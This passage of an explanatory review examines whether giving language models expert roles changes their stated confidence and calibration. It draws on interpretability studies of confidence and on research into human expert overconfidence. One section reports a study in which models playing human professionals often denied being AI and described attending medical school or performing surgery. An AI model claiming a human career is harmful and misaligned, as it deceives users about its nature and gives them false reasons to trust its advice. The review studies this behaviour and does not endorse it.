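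The drop in following exact instructions was far larger and occurred in every model, and length explained almost none of it. The models had the most trouble with rules about the body of the answer, such as forbidden words, and less with titles and section labels. One user asked for a search pattern and prohibited commas. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern, but as an "analyst" it added an explanation that contained four commas and noted that the pattern had none "as per your instruction".

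An expert role could affect calibration indirectly. If it makes a model less likely to follow instructions about the body of an answer, it might also make the model less likely to follow an instruction such as "say when you are unsure." Ji and colleagues didn't test that kind of instruction.

### Disclaimers and advice to see a professional

In medicine, models may admit their limits by saying that they aren't doctors or by suggesting that the user see one. Such disclaimers had become rare by 2025, even when models weren't given a role. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% by 2025.

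*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found a higher disclaimer rate, 11%, in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the models did so in fewer than 2%. An expert role could hardly lower the rate for those 21 models.

The same study varied who was asking. The models recommended consulting a professional 95% of the time when the question came from a patient or caregiver, and 66% of the time when it came from a clinician. Disclaimers fell from 14% to 6%. The change is partly sensible, since a clinician already is a professional. Here the models were adjusting to the user's expertise. If a model responded to its own assigned expertise in the same way, it would give fewer warnings even to users who are not professionals.

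### Models that claim a human career

Many expert roles include a human biography, such as "decades of research experience". Diep (2026), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested whether models given such a role still acknowledged being AI. Sixteen open-weight models played a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner and a classical musician. For comparison, they also answered with no role and as an "AI assistant". In each conversation, Diep asked four questions about the model's knowledge, reasoning and limitations, starting with where its knowledge came from, which produced 19,200 answers in total.

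A judge model counted an answer as disclosure if the answering model acknowledged being an AI, even indirectly, for example by describing its training or denying human experience. Models disclosed being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers under both neutral conditions but in only 36.2% under the professional roles. Some models described attending medical school and performing surgery.

The rate was 60.1% for the financial advisor, 34.3% for the business owner, 26.5% for the musician and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question alone, it was 35.4% for the financial advisor and 3.8% for the neurosurgeon. The profession may not be the reason for this gap, because the neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned specialist with 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the financial advisor prompt described someone who had helped hundreds of clients. Diep tried only one wording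 for each role.

In professional roles, individual models disclosed that they were AI in anywhere from 2.8% to 74.2% of their answers, and larger models did not reliably disclose this more often. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon role, the disclosure rate was 22.7% with the original prompt. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, while the more general "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%.

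Most of the models could therefore acknowledge being AI while keeping the role. The specific permission raised disclosure by more than 10 points in 12 of the 16 models, with changes ranging from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. The models that didn't disclose being AI were arguably following the prompt, which had assigned them a human career.

A model that claims a surgical career hides the fact that it has never treated a patient and gives the reader a false reason to trust its advice. But this is not a calibration failure, because a model could say that it is an AI and still overstate every answer, or claim to be a surgeon and give accurate probabilities. In one of Diep's example conversations, the model acknowledged uncertainty and limitations while recounting a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

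## Why would a role move confidence without moving knowledge?

An expert role adds no facts about the question, so it isn't surprising that accuracy usually stays about the same. A change in confidence is harder to explain. The model may be imitating the way experts write. It may also produce its stated confidence partly independently of the signals that track correctness. Or stated confidence may reflect how readily the model commits to an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Following the role may also interfere with recalling facts, in which case accuracy would fall while confidence stayed the same.

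Experiments on the inner workings of models support the separate-machinery and commitment explanations, at least for confidence in general. But no published study appears to have traced the effect of an expert role through any of these mechanisms, so each explanation of that effect is still an inference.

### Imitating the people in the training text

A model that learns to predict text also learns how different kinds of people write. An expert role may signal whose writing to continue. If the experts in the training text sound confident, the model's answers will too.

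In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested how expressions of certainty affect models' accuracy. They followed each trivia question with the start of an answer, using 50 phrases such as "I think it's..." and "I'm certain it's...". GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after phrases that weakened the claim and 40% after phrases that strengthened it. On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, with 82% after weakening phrases and 79% after strengthening ones.

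Zhou and colleagues searched the Stack Exchange section of the Pile, a public collection of training text, for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. "I'm sure" and "it must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions but only 104 times in answers. "It could be" and "maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people answering used "I think" to correct them politely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models mimic this usage instead of expressing uncertainty of their own.

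These counts don't fit well with the idea that an expert role makes a model sound surer, because the people with the answers hedged more. Other expert writing, such as textbooks, may hedge less. So if a model in an expert role imitates expert writing, its confidence should change, but we can't tell in which direction. Imitation could explain either a bolder tone or the extra caveats that Xiao and colleagues noticed in answers given in a role.

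Imitation should affect token probabilities as well as stated confidence, because the model uses the same next-token predictions for both. The phrases in the 2023 experiment had a small effect of this kind. When GPT-3 answered a TriviaQA question correctly, it gave the right answer an average probability of 55% after strengthening phrases and 53% after weakening ones. The size of the change should also depend on the question's difficulty, if experts write differently about settled and open questions.

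Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for imitation by tracing stated confidence back to training documents. For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would push the model in the same direction as training on the model's own response. The documents matched to the question and answer had more influence than the others in about 44% of pairwise comparisons for OLMo2-13B and about 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B.

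The larger model may therefore have learned more about how people talk about confidence than about when confidence is justified. But the results hardly changed when the researchers left the model's stated number out of the calculation. They take this to mean that the method is robust. It also suggests that the method reveals little about why a model gave a particular number.

If a role only changes whose text a model continues, the model's knowledge should stay intact. Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) by giving Llama 3.3 70B the roles of historical figures such as Darwin. They used a truth probe, a simple formula trained to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads). With the role in its prompt, the model always claimed the assigned identity, but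 the probe still scored the figure's outdated beliefs much like other false statements.

Even after further training on 300 in-character answers for each figure, the model defended an outdated belief only 14% of the time when challenged, and it often withdrew the claim while staying in character. These roles involved outdated beliefs rather than superior knowledge, and Sturgeon and colleagues didn't measure confidence. The probe may also track how plausible a statement sounds. Still, this is the closest direct evidence that a role can change what a model writes while barely changing which statements it represents internally as true.

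### Components that write high confidence

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of activations for each token, and the components in each layer read this list and add to its values. The final list determines how likely each possible next token is, so researchers can look for the components that make "95" more likely than "20" when a model reports its confidence.

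Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, did this with two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered factual questions and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers copied the conversation and changed only the model's answer, replacing it with the correct one. In one case, they changed the model's description of Henry Feilden from architect to politician.

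They measured the model's preference for high numbers just before it wrote its rating:

$$\text{preference} = \text{mean logit of high numbers} - \text{mean logit of low numbers}$$

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The high numbers were six values from 70 to 99, and the low numbers were six values from 0 to 30. The researchers kept the cases where inserting the correct answer sharply reduced the model's preference for the high numbers over the low ones.

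The researchers then compared the twins to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Each model has more than 500,000 possible connections. Cutting the 3,000 strongest removed 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on the two sets of questions they tested this on. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

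Finally, the researchers changed what those components did. They calculated the average difference in activations between the twins and subtracted a fraction of it from ten components while the model was rating its confidence. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, subtracting half the difference cut Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.063 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.146. The model had already given its answers, so its accuracy couldn't change.

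Subtracting 60% of the difference lowered the ECE further, to 0.020, but raised the Brier score to 0.161. Since calibration had improved, the worse Brier score means the ratings had become less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The intervention helped less on MMLU, where the best setting lowered Llama's ECE from 0.171 to 0.074.

These components seem to respond more to whether an answer is the model's own than to whether it is right. Qwen's preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 on average when its answer was replaced with the correct one, by 7.7 with a different wrong answer, and by 8.7 with an unrelated phrase of similar length. For Feilden's occupation, the wrong answer was "priest" and the unrelated phrase was "board game". Only about three of the ten most important components were also among the top ten for retrieving the fact.

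This insensitivity to truth arises partly because Zhao and colleagues kept only cases in which the correct answer made the model less confident. In cases where the correct answer made the model more confident, the ten most important components were completely different. The models may therefore have one set of components that inflates confidence and another that responds when an answer is right.

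If an expert role strengthened the components that inflate confidence, it would raise the model's stated confidence on both right and wrong answers but barely change the probabilities of the answer tokens.

### Turning stated confidence up and down

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, changed stated confidence without first finding individual components. They asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters to rate their chances of solving each problem, using 11 versions of the prompt that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each problem, they took the average activations when the model stated more than 75% confidence and subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%. They averaged these differences over all problems to get a direction, $v$.

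They then added a multiple of this direction, rescaled to suit the size of the model's activations, while the model was writing its rating:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. This technique is called activation steering. The table shows the models' average stated confidence on MMLU questions at each value of $\alpha$.

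| Strength (α) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.9% | 25.8% | 62.2% |
| −0.50 | 21.4% | 35.5% | 64.1% |
| −0.25 | 28.3% | 45.6% | 66.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 48.5% | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| 0.25 | 65.6% | 60.8% | 71.3% |
| 0.50 | 73.0% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| 0.75 | 88.3% | 97.9% | 77.0% |

Miao and Ungar describe the relationship as approximately linear. This description fits Llama reasonably well, but Mistral's confidence rose by less than a point at one step and by 27 points at the next. The direction also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the models, though their confidence had less room to rise. The instruction-tuned Llama's stated confidence was already 87.8% without steering, and the strongest steering raised it only to 95.8%.

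The researchers also trained a probe on Qwen's activations to predict how often the model would solve a problem. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate, although the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. The direction this probe used was almost at right angles to the direction for stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means a right angle, and 1 means the same direction).

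A little algebra shows why right angles matter. If $w$ is the direction that carries information about accuracy, the reading after steering is

$$w \cdot \tilde{h} = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

When $w$ and $v$ are at right angles, $w \cdot v$ is zero and the reading doesn't change, no matter how large the push is. An expert role that moved the activations along $v$ could therefore raise stated confidence without changing the model's internal estimate of its accuracy. The rise would be similar on easy and hard questions.

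However, this independence depends on the prompt. In a related comparison, where Qwen rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, the two directions were opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63 at one layer. Steering confidence up or down in that setting also lowered accuracy. Many users ask for an answer and a confidence rating together, so a role that shifted confidence might also change their answers.

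One of the 11 prompts came close to an expert role. Its note called the model "a capable mathematical problem solver" and told it not to underestimate itself. The researchers expected confidence ratings of 60% to 80% with this note and 95% to 100% with no note. These expected ranges are a poor guide to what a role would do, though they suggest that calling the model capable lowers its confidence. The note also asked for honesty, and Qwen's unsteered average on maths problems in the main experiment was only 66%.

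A model also may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. A probe could detect that a chain contained an error, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but it was close to chance at predicting whether that error would lead to a wrong final answer. An expert role could leave such internal signals intact and still change how the model uses them.

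### Confidence as commitment

Models seem to form much of their confidence as they answer, before they are asked for a number. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) swapped activations between questions in Gemma 3 27B. When they replaced the activations at the line break right after a high-confidence answer with those from the same point after a low-confidence answer, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it.

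The activations at that point also explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. This qualifies the idea of separate machinery, because the model seems to evaluate its answer in some way and not just add a habitual number. This finding does not show what the evaluation measures.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this with a method borrowed from experiments in which rats make a choice and then decide whether to wait for a reward. A model answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". The model had not been told about this choice when it gave its rating.

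Kumaran then compared how well the rating predicted the later choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice. Token probabilities showed no such difference.

This gap alone doesn't prove that stated confidence measures anything besides correctness. Suppose confidence is just a noisy estimate of whether an answer is correct, and the model shows the answers it rates above 60% and withholds the rest. Confidence would then perfectly predict which answers the model shows, but noise would limit how well it predicts correctness.

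To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. The part of token-probability confidence that stated confidence couldn't account for still predicted correctness, with a median of 0.69.

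The argument depends on token probabilities containing most of the information about correctness that is in the model's rating. That is plausible for those four models. It is less plausible for the four reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning and their stated confidence sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. The basic gap still appeared in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set.

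The activations of Gemma 4 31B support the same interpretation. Right after the model answered, before it was told that it could withhold the answer, a probe predicted its later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations toward low confidence, along a direction specific to stated confidence, made the model withhold more answers.

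On this account, an expert role would raise stated confidence if it made the model more inclined to commit to its answers. The model would also withhold fewer answers, and the biggest changes would be on those it might otherwise have withheld. Its token probabilities could stay the same.

The refusals in the Wharton experiment are suggestive evidence that a role can change a model's confidence without changing its knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer more often when it was given a role from outside the question's field, with no sign that its knowledge had changed. But the researchers didn't ask the model for its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the role lowered it.

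### Does following the role interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues offered "a possible explanation" for the lower MMLU scores, that instruction-following interferes with recall, but they didn't test it by looking inside the models. Unlike the other accounts, this one implies that a role could harm calibration by lowering accuracy, even if confidence doesn't change.

Their indirect evidence comes from comparing models. Models trained more heavily to obey system messages tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU when given an expert role. They also gained more from a "Safety Monitor" role, which in one test raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. We would expect this pattern if both effects came from obeying the role, but models from different companies differ in many other ways. Comparing successive training stages of one model would be a better test.

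Two other results don't fit this account easily. In the reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, every role raised the MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever profession it named. The researchers attributed this to the longer prompt, so extra role text doesn't always compete with the task. Ji and colleagues also found that roles made all eight of their models worse at following exact instructions. If a role simply engaged instruction-following, it should have made them better. The account could still hold if obeying the role crowds out other instructions as well as facts, but it would then need a description of what competes with what.

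If this account is right, the loss should be greatest on questions that depend on recall. Token probabilities should change too, because a model that recalls a fact less reliably should give the right answer a lower probability.

### Telling the explanations apart

None of these papers makes predictions about expert roles and calibration in this form. The table sets out what each explanation implies.

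| Explanation | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Where the effect is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Rises or falls, depending on which experts the model imitates | Change | Where experts write most differently from the model's usual style |
| Separate machinery | Rises | Barely change | Similar on all questions, except near 100% |
| Commitment | Rises, and the model withholds fewer answers | Barely change | Answers the model might have withheld |
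| Interference with recall | Stays about the same while accuracy falls | Right answers become less likely | Questions that depend on remembered facts |

The existing experiments with roles and praise don't all support the same explanation, so more than one mechanism may be at work. Praise raised stated confidence and halved its correlation with token probabilities, as separate machinery or commitment would predict, though irrelevant text had weaker versions of both effects. The emergency-care roles changed the token probabilities of the answers themselves, which fits imitation better, since someone who works in an emergency department might well choose emergency care more often.

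The superforecaster experiment offers a hint about whether a role pushes all answers equally. The role moved forecasts 3.7 points further from 50% on average. If it had done so by stretching every distance in proportion, the spread of those distances would have grown by the same 28% as their average. We can work out the spread from the published averages and standard deviations:

$$\text{Var}(|p-50|) = \text{Var}(p) + (\bar{p}-50)^2 - \bigl(\overline{|p-50|}\bigr)^2$$

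This gives a standard deviation of 13.6 points without the role and 14.2 with it, whereas proportional stretching would have raised it to 17.3. A similar shift in most forecasts fits these figures better, as we would expect if the machinery is separate. However, the figures combine four models, so different effects in different models could be canceling out.

A role can also have the same effect inside the model on every question but change its ratings by different amounts. Suppose a role adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every rating, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A rating of 50% rises to 62%, 80% to 87%, and 98% to 98.8%. An experimenter who saw large rises on hard questions and almost none on easy ones could wrongly conclude that the role's effect inside the model depended on difficulty.

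A more direct test would use a model whose activations researchers can read. They could ask the same questions with and without an expert role and measure how far the role moved the activations along the direction for stated confidence. They could then cancel only that movement and ask for the confidence ratings again. If the ratings returned to the baseline, the role must have changed them mainly through that direction.

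An expert role might change stated confidence by a route that the steering experiments haven't identified, as a cynical role seems to do with empathy. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), a cynical role greatly lowered the empathy scores of models' replies but moved their activations very little along the direction used to steer empathy. About 97% of the squared size of the shift that roles caused lay outside the directions the researchers had found.

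## Are human experts overconfident, and does being called an expert make people so?

Human experts are often overconfident, though not usually more so than novices who answer the same questions. Experts who get quick, clear feedback can be very well calibrated. People who know a subject well are less likely than others to claim knowledge they don't have, but people who think they know it well are more likely to. Telling a model it is an expert is more like giving a person that belief than giving them the knowledge.

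### More case material, more confidence

In 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published a well-known experiment on experts' confidence, which Plous (1993) describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates read the case of Joseph Kidd, a 29-year-old war veteran, in four parts covering his current work, his childhood, his school and college years, and his time in the army. After each part, they answered the same questions about his personality, choosing from five options and rating their confidence from 20% (a guess) to 100%.

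After the first part, they were right 26% of the time, and their average confidence was 33%. Each further part made them more confident, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

The experiment is better evidence about information than about expertise. The psychologists' and students' ratings didn't differ significantly, so Oskamp combined them, but with eight psychologists the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Earlier studies by Oskamp and by Lewis Goldberg had found that experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than inexperienced ones.

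### Weather forecasters and physicians

Some experts are almost perfectly calibrated. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed American programs in which weather forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures, and concluded that they could do so reliably. Plous plots accuracy against stated probability for rain forecasts from Murphy and Winkler's later work, and the two match closely at every level.

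On the same chart, he plots physicians' estimates of the chance that a patient had pneumonia, most of which were too high. The estimates come from a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, first published in 1981, of physicians treating real patients at an outpatient clinic. Even so, the researchers report in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* that the physicians recognized which symptoms were more informative and seemed to take proper account of how common pneumonia was.

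The weather forecasters showed nearly the opposite pattern. Their rain forecasts for the US National Weather Service were relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in discrimination, according to *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*.

In a later survey, Daniel Morgan and colleagues asked 553 physicians, nurses and physician assistants in eight US states to estimate the chance of disease in four clinical scenarios, as the limbic reported in *Doctors overestimate disease likelihood in common clinical scenarios*. For a patient with a positive chest X-ray, attending physicians (the most senior group) put the chance of pneumonia at 95%, when the scientific evidence supported 46% to 65%. Even so, they came closer to the evidence than residents or nurse practitioners did, according to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*.

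But overestimating the chance of disease is not always overconfidence. For a patient with a negative X-ray, the attending physicians put the chance of pneumonia at 50%, while the evidence supported 10% to 19%. A physician who said 15% would have been more certain, because that means an 85% chance of no pneumonia. The physicians leaned toward disease whether or not this made them sound surer. The emergency-care roles that Abdullahi and colleagues tested may have had a similar effect on medical models.

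Physicians may also lean toward disease because missing a serious illness is worse than treating one that isn't there. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* (2008) examined a similar imbalance in physicians' predictions of how long patients would survive. It found that guessing too high and guessing too low did have unequal consequences for physicians, but that their underlying beliefs were also poorly calibrated, so the unequal consequences can explain only part of the error.

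### What feedback does

Weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and they get regular feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows within a day whether it rained, and makes a similar forecast the next morning. Plous says expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* likewise concludes that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that everyday life rarely provides this.

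Emergency physicians also receive little or no consistent feedback on their diagnoses, although they want to know what happened to their patients, according to the University of Utah's *Dr. Barbara Jones Awarded Grant from Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation* (2020). The grant was to develop a measure of how well they diagnose pneumonia.

The feedback that physicians do get can mislead them. Physicians at one outpatient clinic relied on chest X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They learned which symptoms went with pneumonia from the patients they X-rayed, and came to favor those symptoms over others that predicted the disease better across all patients. A physician could see many diagnoses confirmed this way without learning about the cases they missed.

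Training doesn't improve calibration equally on every task. When 56 pediatricians at different stages of training estimated the chance of a positive result for 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures, those with more training were better calibrated on the X-rays, but calibration on the throat cultures didn't improve consistently with training.

Even complete feedback takes time to reveal miscalibration. Suppose the events to which an expert gives an 80% chance really happen 70% of the time. After $n$ such forecasts, the standard error of the observed frequency is

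$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

The expert needs about 84 forecasts made at 80% confidence for the 10-point shortfall to be twice its standard error. A weather forecaster could collect those in a year or two, but a specialist who forecasts a few elections or wars each decade will never make that many.

But some forecasts remain hard even with frequent feedback. Among about 169,000 rain forecasts that The Weather Channel issued for 42 US locations between 2004 and 2006, those for less than three days ahead were relatively well calibrated, while those for later days were less reliable. The channel's policy of avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain also affected the numbers.

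### Political experts and superforecasters

Political forecasters seldom get quick or clear feedback, because outcomes can take years to arrive and a vague prediction can fit almost any of them. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts with numerical probabilities from 284 experts in politics and economics. The experts were generally overconfident, simple formulas outperformed them, and specialists did no better than experts from other fields.

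How the experts reasoned mattered more than their credentials. Those who explained events through one big idea, whom Tetlock called "hedgehogs", were worse calibrated than the "foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their conclusions. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties, where they had the most knowledge to support a favorite theory.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions had clear answers and deadlines, and forecasts were scored against the outcomes. Each year, the project picked out roughly the top 2% of its forecasters and called them superforecasters. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether the skill extended to laboratory tasks, such as giving consistent judgments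 and following the rules of probability. The superforecasters did as well as or better than less successful forecasters and undergraduates.

Over three years, the confidence of the tournament's other forecasters also roughly matched their accuracy. As new information came in, both rose at about the same rate, whereas in Oskamp's experiment only confidence rose. The forecasters were volunteers who knew they would be scored, and some had training in probability, so they differed from Oskamp's readers in more than feedback.

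People are called superforecasters only after making many accurate forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that told models they were superforecasters, although the models had not earned the title this way. The models' forecasts became more extreme but did not score measurably better.

### Better estimates, narrower ranges

To test whether knowledge itself improves calibration, researchers need to compare experts and novices on the same questions. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, did this with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Everyone answered 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one set and novice on the other. For each question, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true answer.

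On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts knew more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, which offset the advantage.

A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the distance from the midpoint of a range to the true value follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the range extends a distance $h$ on either side. The share of ranges that contain the truth is

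$$\text{hit rate} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{h}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio $h/\sigma$ matters, so an expert who halves both the error and the width has the same hit rate as before. A 44% hit rate implies a ratio of about 0.58, and a 90% hit rate requires 1.64. Under this model, the experts would have needed ranges nearly three times as wide to justify their stated confidence.

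The balance was less exact on questions that asked for a quantity, such as a number of students or a sum of money. The experts' hit rate on these questions was 43% and the novices' was 36%, a reliable difference. The experts' midpoints were again closer to the truth, but this time their ranges weren't narrower. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough on the IT questions, where the true values averaged over 27 billion.

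These "experts" had background knowledge but no practice at the task. A student can know the university well without ever having estimated what share of its undergraduates come from San Diego. In their review, McKenzie and colleagues note that studies of people who make such judgments for a living have mixed results. Currency experts made better point forecasts than novices, but the two groups' 90% ranges contained the true value about as often, between 40% and 56% of the time for forecasts a day or a week ahead. Professional auditors came much closer to their stated confidence, with 93% of true values inside their 98% ranges, but the researchers had trained them in probability and let them revise their answers.

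In a second experiment, 136 other students looked at the percentage questions and predicted how often each group's ranges would contain the truth. They expected hit rates of about 75% for experts and 48% for novices, which was close for novices but about 30 percentage points too high for experts. They correctly predicted that experts would give narrower ranges centered closer to the truth, but apparently didn't see that the narrower ranges would remove most of the experts' advantage.

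### When experts are wrong

The students' expectations were partly right, because on other tasks experts are less overconfident than nonexperts. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But they were at least as confident as nonexperts in their wrong answers, and they scored about as low on resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

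*The Overconfidence Game*, an account by the study's funder, the Templeton Foundation, explains how these results fit together. The experts were better calibrated overall because they got more answers right, not because they knew which of their answers were wrong. The made-up figures below show how this can happen. In the last column, the nonexpert has the expert's confidence but not the expert's knowledge.

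| | Nonexpert | Expert | Nonexpert with an expert's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Confidence in right answers | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 70% | 81% | 77.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 20 | 6 | 27.5 |

The expert in this example is more confident in wrong answers than the nonexpert, but far less overconfident on average, because the expert gives only half as many wrong answers. Having the expert's confidence without the extra right answers makes calibration worse.

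### Why hard tasks produce overestimation

Experts often answer harder questions than other people do, and difficulty alone can make anyone look overconfident. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain or irrational. After a quiz, people have only a rough sense of how well they did. If it felt much harder than they expected, they reasonably estimate a score between the one they originally expected and the one their impression of the quiz suggests.

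In their model, a person expects a score of $m$ before the quiz and comes away with an impression $y$, which is right on average but contains some error. The best estimate of the true score $X$ is

$$E[X \mid y] = w\,m + (1-w)\,y, \qquad w = \frac{v_E}{v_S + v_L + v_E}$$

Here $v_E$ is the variance of the error in the impression, $v_S$ is how much quizzes vary in difficulty, and $v_L$ is how much individuals vary in skill or luck. The less reliable the impression, the more weight $w$ the original expectation gets. (The paper prints $v_L + v_E$ on top of the fraction, but then even people who knew their score exactly would misjudge it, which contradicts the paper's own argument. The direction of the predictions is the same either way.)

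When people estimate their own quiz scores, they rely partly on how well they originally expected to do. Their estimates are therefore too high after a hard quiz, where they score below that expectation, and too low after an easy one. People know even less about how others did, so they rely more on their original expectation when they estimate other people's scores. They should therefore rank themselves too low after a hard quiz and too high after an easy one.

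Moore and Healy tested this with 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes: one easy, one medium and one hard on each of six topics. Before and after each quiz, participants estimated the probability of each score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned more money for more accurate probabilities, under a rule much like the Brier score.

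| Quiz difficulty | Actual score | Own estimate afterward | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

After the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores but believed they had done worse than others. Across the 18 quizzes, overestimation and overplacement correlated at −0.64.

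Participants had expected to get 5.36 questions right on average, so these figures give a rough value for $w$. It was $(1.50-0.71)/(5.36-0.71)$, or about 17%, on the hard quizzes and about 6% on the easy ones. People seem to have had a better sense of their score on the easy quizzes. Moore and Healy suggest that anyone who names the capital of the United States correctly knows it, whereas a guess at the best-selling album of all time could easily be right or wrong.

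Part of the overestimation on hard quizzes may have a simpler cause. The average score was 0.71, so participants had little room to underestimate, and any probability they gave to higher scores raised their estimates.

Feedback didn't eliminate overestimation on hard quizzes, even though participants saw the correct answers, their own score and the other person's after every quiz. Overestimation went from 1.15 in the first three rounds to 0.63 in the last three, but the researchers found no significant steady decline. They argue that if people are already making sensible inferences from poor information, feedback has little to improve. Eighteen quizzes also provide far less practice than a weather forecaster gets, and participants couldn't tell in advance how hard the next quiz would be.

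The model doesn't explain every kind of overconfidence. Participants also gave ranges that were too narrow. The scores they gave a combined probability of about 90% included the true score only 73% of the time. The figure was 55% before a quiz and 86% afterward, so better information reduced this overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

### Feeling like an expert

People's claims to expertise correlate only modestly with their later performance, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning found that complete beginners are not overconfident, but that they become strikingly so after a little learning and remain so until their skill catches up. They call this the "beginner's bubble" (Association for Psychological Science, *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*).

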